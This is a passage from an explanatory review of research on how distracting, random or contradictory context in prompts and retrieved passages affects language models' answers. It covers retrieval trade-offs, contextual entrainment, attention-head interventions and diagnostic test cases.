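The system first splits its documents into passages. Several of the studies below use about 21 million passages from Wikipedia, each 100 words long. A small language model turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, and scores each passage by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

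score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question. With either method, the k highest-scoring passages go into the prompt. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that compares the question with each of the top passages and reorders them.

Retrievers score passages by how closely they resemble the question, so a passage can score highly without answering it. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone asking for the colour of Napoleon's horse. A passage about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse would score highly but would not help.

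Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how much parental leave part-time staff get. One passage in the company's files gives the full-time entitlement, and another explains how to reduce it for part-time hours. The search ranks them 3rd and 14th. If the prompt includes the top five passages (k = 5), it contains only one of the two the model needs, along with four others, perhaps about sick leave and holidays. The model can't work out the answer, and may give the full-time figure instead. With k = 20, the prompt contains both passages and 18 others. Raising k from 5 to 20 doubles recall, the share of needed passages that the search finds, from 50% to 100%, but halves precision, the share of retrieved passages that the model needs, from 20% to 10%.

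Real searches involve the same trade-off. In Cuconasu and colleagues' tests, BM25's top four passages included one containing the answer for 52% of questions, and its top ten did for 67%. Going from four passages to ten therefore adds 600 passages to the prompts for every 100 questions, but supplies the answer for only about 14 more questions.

Retrieving exactly as many passages as a question needs can miss evidence, because some of the needed passages rank too low. Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this method on questions that require two to four facts. It produced exactly correct answers 12.8% of the time, compared with 14.1% when the system always retrieved five passages. Larger collections make this worse. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), the collection grew from 66 chunks of text to 5,730.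 The number of chunks that had to be retrieved to find all the evidence rose moderately for questions that depend on one fact, but more than ninefold for those that depend on two. However, retrieving more passages does not always improve the answers. In a test on technical documentation in *LARAG* (2026), retrieving ten passages gave the highest recall but not the best overall accuracy.

### Random passages that seemed to help

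Cuconasu and colleagues tested how much different kinds of passage harm a model's answers. They took 10,000 real Google queries, each with a Wikipedia passage known to contain the answer, and gave both to four small models from 2023. They then added some distracting passages, which ranked highly in the search but did not contain the answer, and some random passages from Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama-2-7B answered correctly.

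| Passages added | Distracting, answer passage last | Random, answer passage last | Distracting, answer passage first | Random, answer passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 | 45.9 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 | 27.5 | 31.1 |
| 10 | 37.2 | 55.8 | 25.4 | 33.9 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 | 25.8 | 35.3 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 | 23.5 | 34.7 |

A single distracting passage lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points. Random passages did less harm, and adding 14 of them raised accuracy slightly when the answer passage came last, directly before the question. In one example, the question was who owned the *Millennium Falcon* before Han Solo. According to the answer passage, Solo won it from Lando Calrissian. The model answered "Han Solo" when given only that passage, but answered correctly when random passages about a novelist and the history of Android were placed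 before it.

The study's best-known figure, an improvement of up to 35%, comes from a more realistic test in which the search did not always find the answer. Adding random passages to four retrieved ones raised Llama-2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative gain of 35% but only about 7 percentage points. Passages from Reddit and strings of random words also helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that the models' attention had been concentrated on too few words and that random text spread it out. The entropy of the attention, which is higher when attention is more spread out, roughly tripled when they added random passages, but they did not consider the question settled.

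*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the results and found a simpler explanation by examining the wrong answers. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens and told the model to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer, while the software cut off every reply after 15 tokens. Many wrong answers were incomplete, or were refusals even though the answer was in the prompt. These failures were more common when the prompt contained few documents, so adding random text appeared to help.

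Llama-3-8B was the most extreme case. With the original prompt, its accuracy was 14.6% with only the answer passage and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. Nearly three-quarters of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a blank line to fill in.

Mazuryk and colleagues then used the models' normal chat format, allowed 100 tokens, and removed the instructions about length and refusal. Llama-3-8B scored 87.0% with the answer passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages. The other four models lost 0.2 to 2.6 points. Another wording of the instructions produced somewhat larger changes, from a gain of 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B to a loss of 5 for Llama-2. So random passages seem to have little effect on models that can answer normally.

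The new tests did not include distracting passages. The awkward prompt may also have caused some of the harm these passages did in the original study, so the table probably isn't a good guide to how much harm they do. Other reports at the time found that noise could help. Wu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Wu and colleagues behind SaliTrap, sorted retrieval noise into seven types in a test called NoiserBench. According to Mazuryk and colleagues, they found that some types improved performance. It would be worth checking whether those benefits also depend on the prompt.

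### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Distracting passages vary widely in how much harm they do. To measure this, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, showed a model a question with one passage that did not contain the answer. They told it to answer only from the passage, and to write "NO-RESPONSE" if it could not. They defined the distracting effect of passage p on question q as

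DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

A passage has a distracting effect near 0 if the model is almost certain to recognise that the passage doesn't answer the question, and near 1 if the model is almost certain to answer anyway.

Passages that the search ranked higher were more distracting, and adding a reranker made the top passages even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues argue that the irrelevant passages a better search still returns are also the ones most likely to mislead the model. Cuconasu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a search model trained to reject passages that only seem relevant. The distracting passages it returned lowered Llama-2's accuracy to 40.7%, compared with 42.8% for those from their usual search model. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) reports that retrieving more passages with a strong search model improved answers at first, then stopped helping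 or made them worse, while with BM25 more passages mostly kept helping.

Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of distracting passage. Some only discussed a related topic. Others gave a wrong answer in a hypothetical situation, denied a wrong answer, or presented one as uncertain. On average, passages that presented a wrong answer as uncertain were the most distracting, and passages that only discussed a related topic were the least.

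A passage's distracting effect also predicts whether adding it lowers accuracy when the answer is in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with the answer passage alone, and how many points it lost when a weakly distracting passage (an effect below 0.2) or a strongly distracting one (above 0.8) was added.

| Model | Answer passage only (%) | Points lost, weakly distracting passage | Points lost, strongly distracting passage |
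|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |

Strongly distracting passages lowered every model's score by about 6 to 11 points, including that of the model with 70 billion parameters. The same passages tended to distract all seven models.

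The measure can overstate how distracting a passage is. Falcon-3-3B often ignored the instruction to write "NO-RESPONSE", so nearly every passage seemed to distract it. A high score can also reflect a reasonable reading of the passage. One question asked when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the correct answer was April 2005. A retrieved passage mentioned episodes that began airing there in September 2007, and it received the maximum score of 1.0 with all seven models. Someone who saw only that passage might well answer 2007 too. Llama-3.2-3B still answered 2007 when the prompt also contained the passage with the 2005 date, which is a clearer mistake because the earlier date must be the first.

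### Passages that contradict the answer

Passages that assert a wrong answer seem particularly harmful. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports an experiment that started with sets of documents containing the answer and changed one document in each set. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy fell from 35.1% to 22.8% when the changed document conflicted with the answer. These percentages match 20 and 13 correct answers out of 57, so the result may depend on very few questions. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that models asked to assess documents were also worse at separating the evidence from passages asserting a plausible wrong answer than from passages about other questions.

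A contradicting passage can cause an error without any salience bias. If two equally credible passages give different dates and the model has no other information, it has no basis for choosing between them. Giving both some weight is sensible, because the prompt normally includes an instruction to rely on the passages, and they were retrieved for their relevance. The conversational objection therefore applies here too, and more strongly than it does to random numbers.

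The objection doesn't apply to every error. One question asked which film featured the song "On the Road Again", and the answer passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage said the song was incorrectly believed to have first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though the two passages agreed and the model had no conflict to resolve. Larger models were much less likely to be misled by the second passage, which had a distracting effect of 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B.

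### How often retrieval makes an answer worse

The experiments with a known answer passage measure harm under controlled conditions, but they don't show how often retrieval does more harm than good. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, had two models answer each question with and without the top five passages from a search. They defined the gain from retrieval as

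gain = log[(quality with passages + ε) / (quality without passages + ε)],

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A negative gain means that the passages made the answer worse. The average gain was positive for Falcon3-10B, but retrieval harmed more than 30% of its answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require two facts.

In their results for the Google queries, the cases where retrieval hurt cancelled nearly half of the gains from the cases where it helped. GPT-4o graded Falcon3-10B's answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and they averaged 0.380 without retrieval and 0.477 with it. Always using the better of the two answers would have given an average of 0.558. Averaged over all the questions, retrieval therefore gained 0.558 − 0.380 = 0.178 where it helped and lost 0.558 − 0.477 = 0.081 where it hurt. On two other sets of questions, the losses cancelled 23% and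 29% of the gains.

The results for the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, depend on the measure of quality. Dado and colleagues conclude that always retrieving is better than never retrieving. But retrieval lowered Llama's average on the Google queries from 0.439 to 0.329 on a measure of whether the reference answer implies the model's answer. The drop may occur because this measure can penalise a correct answer for including extra detail.

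The harm from retrieval was hard to predict from the question alone, with correlations mostly close to zero. A trained model predicted it better when it could also use the retrieved passages, and best when it could compare the answers with and without them (correlations of up to 0.89). Whether retrieval hurts therefore seems to depend less on the type of question than on what the passages contain and what the language model would have answered without them.

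Dado and colleagues also found that skipping retrieval when they expected it to hurt was generally more useful with BM25 than with a newer search model. On one of their quality measures, Falcon3-10B lost 0.055 to harmful retrieval on the Google queries with BM25 and 0.037 with the newer search. This is compatible with the finding that better searches return more distracting passages. A better search also makes fewer mistakes, so the total damage can be smaller even though each irrelevant passage may do more.

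### Whole documents and newer models

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, tested newer models with whole documents, such as research papers, product manuals and financial reports. They used 270 questions, each with one document that contained the answer, and added two or four others of 10 to 40 pages, either on the same topic or random. They drew the random documents from the on-topic distractors for other questions, so the two groups had similar lengths and kinds of source. The documents include tables and images, but the tests with added documents used text versions because the full sets were too large for the models' image and PDF inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

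| Documents added | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Two random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Two on topic | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Four random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Four on topic | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

GPT-5-mini scored lower with on-topic documents than with random ones, by 3.0 points with two documents and 4.1 with four. The difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues combined the two-document and four-document results (p = 0.016). The evidence from the other models is weaker, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored slightly higher with four on-topic documents than with four random ones. Averaged over the three models, four random documents lowered scores by 2.5 points and four on-topic documents lowered them by 4.2.

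Even the result for GPT-5-mini is uncertain. The 4.1-point gap amounts to 11 questions, and Luo and colleagues ran each test only once. The prompts with on-topic documents were also slightly longer, with a median of 278,000 characters for two documents compared with 251,000 for two random ones.

These effects are much smaller than those of the strongly distracting passages in Amiraz and colleagues' study. Newer models may be better at ignoring distractors. The documents may also have been less misleading, because Luo and colleagues chose them for their topic rather than for whether they misled a model, and many may not have contained anything that looked like an answer. Distractors can hurt weaker models much more. Iratni and colleagues found that one distracting passage lowered the performance of Flan-T5-XL, a much older model, by more than 26% on questions that require two facts.

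### Length without distraction

Adding a document also makes the prompt longer, which can cause errors by itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the information in short problems and the question. They also had the models recite the problems to check whether the models could still find the information. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy in solving them dropped by 24%.

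Essays contain details that might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. In one example, x₁ is 100, x₂ equals x₁, x₃ is x₂ + 46, and the model must find x₃. Without filler, the model answered 146. After 25,000 blank spaces, it wrote that x₂ equals 100, then said it did not have the value of x₂ and could not answer.

Finally, Du and colleagues stopped the models from attending to the filler. The models could use only the information and the question, as in the short version, but the two were still far apart. With 30,000 hidden tokens between them, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 66.5% on grade-school arithmetic, and from 97% to 47% on adding three numbers from a list. The researchers suggest that training leaves models less able to handle information at such distances.

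This can't be salience bias, because there was no detail for the model to overweight. But it can look like salience bias in a test that compares a short prompt with a longer one, as *Lost in the Noise* did by adding random documents.

Length mattered less for the stronger models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on arithmetic and 1 on multiple-choice questions, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on arithmetic. In Luo and colleagues' tests with newer models, adding four random documents roughly tripled the prompt's length, to a median of 362,000 characters, but lowered scores by only 2.5 points on average.

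The number of documents may also matter separately from length. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) kept prompt length and the position of the relevant information constant, and found that models had more difficulty when the text came from more documents.

### Similar topics and rival answers

Distracting passages generally do more harm than random ones, which suggests that a passage has to look relevant to change an answer. But sharing the question's topic is not enough. The passages that Claude wrote on related topics were the least distracting of the four kinds, even though some contained the right type of answer. For a question about when Abraham Lincoln was born, one gave the birth date of his son Robert.

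When asked about "On the Road Again", Falcon-3-3B answered correctly despite a weakly distracting passage that named two films featuring other songs by the same singer, Willie Nelson. It answered incorrectly when the passage connected a film to the song in the question. Both prompts contained a wrong film title, so the title's presence alone doesn't explain the error. A wrong title seems to have misled the model only when the text connected it to the question.

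This is only one example, and the broader comparison of weakly and strongly distracting passages is partly circular. Amiraz and colleagues called a passage strongly distracting if the model tried to answer from it, so it isn't surprising that such passages also caused wrong answers.

Mentioning an answer could also have an effect on its own that these experiments miss. As with anchors, the same boost in log-odds would raise the probability of a plausible wrong answer much more than that of an implausible one. Distracting passages tend to mention more plausible answers than random passages do, so they would cause most of the harm even if every mention gave the same boost.

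A better test would put the same wrong answer in an unrelated passage. For example, a passage about a cinema's opening hours could mention *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and a control version could mention a different film or none. If the title were a more probable answer to the question about the song with the first passage than with the control, then mentioning it would be enough to have some effect on the answer. None of these retrieval experiments made that comparison.

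## Measurements inside the model

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether mentioning a word in unrelated text makes it a more probable answer to a short factual question. They read the probabilities of possible answers directly from several models and found that it does, even when the word is random. This effect is called contextual entrainment.

Studies of this kind need access to a model's weights or activations, so they use open models, most of them small and from 2024 or earlier. Some only record activations as the model answers, which can show that a pattern accompanies errors but not that it causes them. Others change one part of the model and check whether the answer changes, which is much better evidence of a cause.

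### Four kinds of context

One of Niu and colleagues' prompts is "Greece is located on the continent of", which the model should complete with "Europe". They put one of four kinds of text before a question like this:

- a related fact, such as "Japan is in Asia"
- an irrelevant fact, such as "Bananas are yellow"
- a single random word, such as "Promotion"
- a counterfactual statement, which is false but concerns a different subject, such as "Japan is in Africa"

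They then compared the model's logit for the mentioned word ("Asia", "yellow", "Promotion" or "Africa") with and without the added text. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting its scores into probabilities. A token whose logit is x higher than another's is eˣ times as probable.

The table shows average probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B over 15 kinds of fact, including capitals, currencies and the colours of fruit.

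| Text before the question | Mentioned word, without the text (%) | Mentioned word, with the text (%) | Correct answer, without the text (%) | Correct answer, with the text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related fact | 0.48 | 3 | 39 | 47 |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.008 | 0.25 | 38 | 35 |
| One random word | 0.03 | 0.35 | 38 | 34 |

The word from an irrelevant fact became about 30 times as probable, and the random word about 10 times. Niu and colleagues give a range of 10 to 100 times for words that start with very low probabilities.

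In this model, the size of the boost hardly depended on whether the text was relevant. The mentioned word's logit rose by 4.1 with a related fact, 4.9 with an irrelevant one and 4.0 with a random word. But in two of the other four models, GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, random words gained less than half as much as words from related facts. False statements also raised the logit more than true ones. So a mention alone seems enough to raise a word's logit, though the meaning of the text affects how much.

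The experiment's one weakness is that the comparison prompt contained no added text. Odd text before a question might make a model less certain in general, and so raise the probability of many unlikely words, including ones that weren't in the prompt. A better control would put a different word in the same place.

### Why the right answer usually stays on top

Adding an irrelevant fact to the prompt raised the probability of the mentioned word from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 400, a difference a user would hardly ever see. The correct answer still had a probability of 35%.

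The boost matters more for a word like "Asia", which is a plausible answer to a question about continents. The closest published averages are for questions about which continent a landmark is on. A related fact raised the probability of the wrong continent from 0.9% to 7% and lowered that of the correct one from 36% to 28%. The correct continent was still well ahead on average, but software that samples from these probabilities would give the wrong one about eight times as often as it would without the fact. On the same questions, an irrelevant fact raised its word's logit slightly more (by 4.4 rather than 3.7), but the word's probability rose only from 0.002% to 0.09%.

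This supports the possibility, left open by the retrieval experiments, that every mention raises a detail's probability by a similar amount but plausible wrong answers cause most of the errors. A detail may therefore need to look relevant to change the final answer, even though mentioning it is enough to change the probabilities.

Related facts also raised the probability of the correct answer, from 39% to 47% on average. When the prompt was only "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model's top continuations included "love" and "football". When a sentence about the main language of Russia came first, the top continuations were words like "Spanish". The added sentence made clear what kind of answer was needed, though it did not contain the answer.

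### How entrainment differs from copying a sequence

Attention heads are components that move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. One known type, the induction head, continues a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "Category 40 ids node struction" and later "Category 40 ids node", induction heads make "struction" the likely next word, even though the phrase means nothing.

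An induction head copies a word only when the words that came before it appear again, whereas contextual entrainment makes "Promotion" more probable as a continuation of a question that shares no words with it. The difference is less clear for related facts. In "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", "The capital of" and "is" both recur, so induction heads may account for some of the boost to "Tokyo". Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, consider even the boost to random words consistent with induction heads, so contextual entrainment and induction may share some mechanisms.

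### Switching off attention heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, far too many to test every combination. Niu and colleagues instead had a training procedure search for the heads behind entrainment:

1. They gave each head a mask, a switch that either leaves its output alone or sets it to zero.
2. During the search, they replaced the abrupt switches with smooth approximations, so that the procedure could improve them in small steps.
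3. The procedure adjusted the masks to increase the correct answer's lead over the mentioned word, with a penalty for switching off more heads.
4. They tested the result on facts that the search had not used.

The model's own weights stayed the same throughout. For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads. Without added text, the wrong capital ranked 1,757th on average among all possible next tokens. Mentioning it in the prompt raised its average rank to 38th, and switching off the heads lowered it to 1,290th. The correct capital's average rank was 1.00 in every condition, so the heads greatly boosted the wrong capital without changing the top answer.

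This is causal evidence that the heads contribute to the boost, but they may do more than copy mentioned words. In one prompt, "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" came before a question about the capital of Nigeria. Berlin ranked second and Moscow fourth, and switching off the heads moved them to 53rd and 68th. The prompt never mentions Berlin, so Berlin's high rank can't be due to entrainment. The model presumably recalled it because the prompt mentions Germany and a capital city.

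The list of heads also varies between searches. Five repeats of the search for capital cities selected between 60 and 96 heads, and any two repeats shared only 32% to 55% of their combined heads. Several different sets may work about equally well. Switching off the original 36 heads reduced performance on simple arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by no more than about 3%.

### Heads shared between kinds of fact

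The search selected a different set of heads for each kind of fact, from 30 heads for national languages to 110 for product manufacturers. Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are task-specific. Zheng and Shi found much more overlap in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026). They used 19 kinds of fact, grouped into four families such as part–whole relations, and compared prompts like "The capital of China is" with and without "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" in front.

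They measured the margin M, which is the correct answer's lead over the mentioned one:

M = logit(Beijing) − logit(Tokyo)

The drop D is how much of that lead the added sentence removes:

D = M(without the sentence) − M(with the sentence)

The recovery R is the share of the drop that switching off a set of heads restores:

R = [M(with the sentence, heads off) − M(with the sentence)] / D

Suppose the margin is 8 without the sentence and 5 with it, so D is 3. If switching off some heads raises the margin from 5 to 7, the recovery is 2/3. A recovery above 1 means the margin ends up higher than it was without the sentence.

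The table shows the average recovery in Llama-3.1-8B after switching off 80 heads, about 8% of the total.

| How the 80 heads were chosen | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Search over all kinds of fact together | 1.46 |
| Search over the same kind of fact | 1.40 |
| Search over the same family of facts | 1.31 |
| Search over the same family, without the heads from the first row | 0.96 |
| Heads that separate searches rarely selected | 0.08 |

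Of the 80 heads from the combined search, 75 also appeared in at least one of the searches limited to a single kind of fact. On average, each of those searches shared about 33 heads with the combined set, compared with 6 expected by chance. Random sets of heads had near-zero or negative recovery. The main pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The combined set did less damage to ordinary fact completion than the sets found for single kinds of fact, so at least part of the mechanism seems to be general.

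However, a recovery of 1.46 means that the intervention does more than cancel the added sentence. Niu and colleagues' results for capital cities show the same pattern. The correct capital's lead was 10.76 without the added text, 7.69 with it, and 13.20 with the heads off, a recovery of about 1.8. The heads may support wrong answers of the right type even when the prompt does not mention those answers. Zheng and Shi also measured recovery only in the roughly three-quarters of test cases where the model originally preferred the correct answer and the added sentence lowered that answer's margin by at least 0.5. Their results therefore do not describe prompts where the added sentence was harmless or helpful.

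### Larger models

Whether entrainment weakens in larger models depends on the text they are given. Kukreja and colleagues measured how much the mentioned word's logit rose in seven Cerebras-GPT models from 2023, which have 111 million to 13 billion parameters.

| Text before the question | Rise in the smallest model | Rise in the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| False answer to the question | 9.69 | 2.30 |
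| Related fact | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant fact | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| One random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |

These false statements directly contradicted the correct answer, for example by naming Munich as Germany's capital before asking what the capital was. They affected larger models less. Pythia, another family of models, showed the same pattern. False and related statements had weaker effects on its larger models, but random words and irrelevant facts had stronger effects.

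Larger models give a bigger boost to irrelevant words in the prompt, which supports Kukreja and colleagues' conclusion that they are worse at ignoring such words. However, they are not more likely to give such a word as the answer. With a random word in the prompt, the correct answer's lead over it was 5.5 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and 8.2 in the largest, because the largest model favoured the correct answer much more strongly to begin with.

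### Whole sentences

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models from seven families to see whether a sentence in the prompt also becomes more probable as an answer. They measured the average change in log-probability per token:

E = average of [log P(token | added sentence, question, earlier tokens) − log P(token | question, earlier tokens)]

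The average covers the tokens of the added sentence, which the researchers treat as a possible answer. On opinion questions, E fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model they tested (0.6 billion parameters) to 3.35 in the largest (32 billion). Adding the sentence to the prompt therefore made the typical token about 50 times as probable in the small model and about 29 times as probable in the large one. Entrainment also weakened with size in other model families and on prompts with true facts, but the boost to false statements grew slightly.

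This partly conflicts with Kukreja and colleagues' results, though the measures are not equivalent. Once a model has produced "Paris is part of", an induction head can supply "France" by copying the next word from the earlier sentence. E therefore probably combines entrainment with sequence copying.

Liu and Chu also measured "distraction", which is how much an added sentence changes the log-probability of an answer that is not in the prompt. It grew with model size. For answers that neither appeared in the prompt nor matched the question, log-probability rose by 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest models and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. The name is a little misleading, because making another answer more probable is not necessarily a mistake. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models pick up the topic and style of the added sentence and favour other sentences like it.

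These results also partly address the missing control in Niu and colleagues' experiment. If extra text simply made all unlikely answers more probable, sentences outside the prompt should have gained about as much as the one inside it. But in Qwen3, the sentence in the prompt gained more than three times as much.

Liu and Chu then switched off 2% to 4% of the attention heads in six models, choosing those that their searches had selected for at least 8 of 16 kinds of fact. Entrainment fell from 2.02 to 1.11 on average, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. The models answered 77.5% of factual questions correctly without added text, 60.7% after a fact about another subject, and 64.5% after the same fact with the heads off. Nearly halving entrainment thus recovered less than a quarter of the lost accuracy. Either the remaining entrainment causes most of the loss,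 or the added fact also causes errors in some other way.

### The pathways that carry an anchor

Owusu and colleagues traced the effect of their slot-machine number inside four Qwen and Llama models. They measured the correct option's lead over the option that matched the anchor, then ranked the connections between the models' components by how much they seemed to affect it. To test a group of connections, they kept it as it was when the prompt contained Xs, and gave everything else the values from the prompt with the number. The share of the effect that the group accounts for is

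f = (lead with the group kept − lead with the number) / (lead with Xs − lead with the number).

They repeated this with groups of different sizes and combined the results into a score, where 1 means that even very small groups account for the whole effect. Their best method for selecting connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, while a similar method for selecting whole components scored 0.60 to 0.71. The first method has an advantage because connections are a finer unit than components, but the result still suggests that anchoring does not come from a few isolated "anchoring heads".

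The models processed low and high anchors through much the same pathways. About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and connections found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. The effect was concentrated in the earlier layers in the Llama family and in the middle to late layers in the Qwen family.

Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is "shallow", meaning it happens mainly in early layers. They disrupted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's internal values and restored them one part at a time to see which parts brought the original answer back. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and no more than the words naming the subject of the question. The method tests cause and effect, but they used only ten questions, all chosen because they had already produced anchoring. Owusu and colleagues' results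 for Qwen suggest that the conclusion doesn't apply to every model.

Neither study shows why a model gives the number any weight. A model that copied numbers automatically and one that wrongly used them as clues could both use the same pathway for low and high anchors. Owusu and colleagues' measure also covers only part of the behaviour, since its correlation with the shift in the models' estimates ranged from 0.18 to 0.75.

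### Attention to distractors

Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking simple counting questions with irrelevant probabilities added, and found that the model attended much more to these distractors when its answer was wrong. This is a correlation in one small model on one kind of question. The attention may have caused the errors, or the model may have returned to the distractors because its reasoning had already gone wrong. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the model has to attend to a distractor somewhat to identify it as irrelevant. A causal test would reduce attention to the distractors and check whether the answers improved.

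### Hidden states and retrieved documents

A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the text at a particular point in the model. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) examined the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which the model uses to produce the start of its answer. They tested three larger models with no document, a relevant document, a distracting document, or a random document retrieved for a different question.

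A random document usually changed the hidden state the most, even though it contained nothing useful, and large changes were associated with declining to answer. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions that it could answer without a document. The base version was trained only to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version was trained further to follow instructions.

| Document | Base, correct (%) | Base, declined (%) | Instruction-tuned, correct (%) | Instruction-tuned, declined (%) |
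|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4 | 3.4 | 90.4 | 3.1 |
| Distracting | 79.5 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 61.8 |
| Random | 89.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 97.6 |

The random document had a large effect on the instruction-tuned model, but not because the model used its details. The model seems to have detected that the document was useless, then declined to answer a question it could answer without the document. This may be reasonable if the prompt tells the model to rely on the document, but it is unhelpful otherwise. A large change in the hidden state therefore does not mean that the model gave an irrelevant detail too much weight.

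The models separated relevant documents less clearly from distracting ones than from random ones. In Llama 4, the hidden states for random documents became distinct after about layer 23, while those for relevant and distracting documents overlapped until about layer 35 and were still not fully separate at the final layer. This fits the finding that passages resembling the question mislead models more often. However, Yeh and Li did not alter the hidden states, so they can't show that the overlap causes errors.

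### What training might contribute

Contextual entrainment does not depend on instruction tuning, because base models show it too. Liu and Chu found almost the same entrainment in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B (2.11 and 2.14, respectively). Yet the added sentences lowered the base version's accuracy by 32 percentage points on average and the tuned version's by only 10. Instruction tuning may therefore help a model answer correctly despite entrainment. But the base version, which has learned only to continue text, may also make some errors by writing more sentences like the one it has just read instead of answering the question.

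However, instruction tuning increased one kind of distraction in Owusu and colleagues' experiment. The tuned version of Qwen shifted further towards both low and high anchors than the base version did. The most important connections also changed. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the base version accounted for 92% of that version's anchoring effect, but the same number chosen from the tuned version accounted for only 29% of it.

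The rewards used in later training can also affect this bias. Lee and colleagues trained models on prompts with distractors, rewarding some only for correct answers and others also for identifying useful information in the prompt. The models given the additional reward followed distractors less often in their reasoning. This shows that training can change the behaviour, but it doesn't show what originally caused it.

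Explanations for the original cause are still conjecture. One is that models trained to predict the next word learn to give every mentioned word a small boost, because a word that has appeared in a text is more likely to appear again than one that has not. They might do so even for a random word placed before a question. Another is that models have learned from texts such as school problems to expect a use for every stated detail. That fits the subtracted kiwis, but it doesn't easily explain the boost to "Promotion". Huang and colleagues attribute models' cognitive biases to human-like patterns in the training text, but did not test this.

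To test this directly, researchers could train otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in how often the stated details matter, then compare how the models respond to irrelevant details. Comparing models that are already trained can't isolate this cause because they differ in too many other ways.

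## Test cases from medicine and law

Doctors and lawyers spend much of their training learning which details in a long account matter. Test cases from their work show how models handle details that a professional would have to weigh, and some researchers have given the same cases to people. But many of these details carry some information, so how much weight they deserve is often harder to judge than in arithmetic problems.

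### ChatGPT and 265 medical residents

For *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (2024), Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede reused five earlier experiments on diagnostic mistakes, in which 265 residents (doctors in specialist training) in the Netherlands read short written cases and named the most likely disease. Each of the 42 cases described a real patient with a confirmed diagnosis. Schmidt and colleagues gave the same cases to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

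The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses with and without the misleading material.

| Misleading material | Residents, without | Residents, with | GPT-4, without | GPT-4, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting finding at the start of the case | 54 | 39 | 58 | 25 |
| Distracting finding at the end of the case | 54 | 44 | 58 | 34 |
| Disruptive patient, first experiment | 64 | 54 | 67 | 50 |
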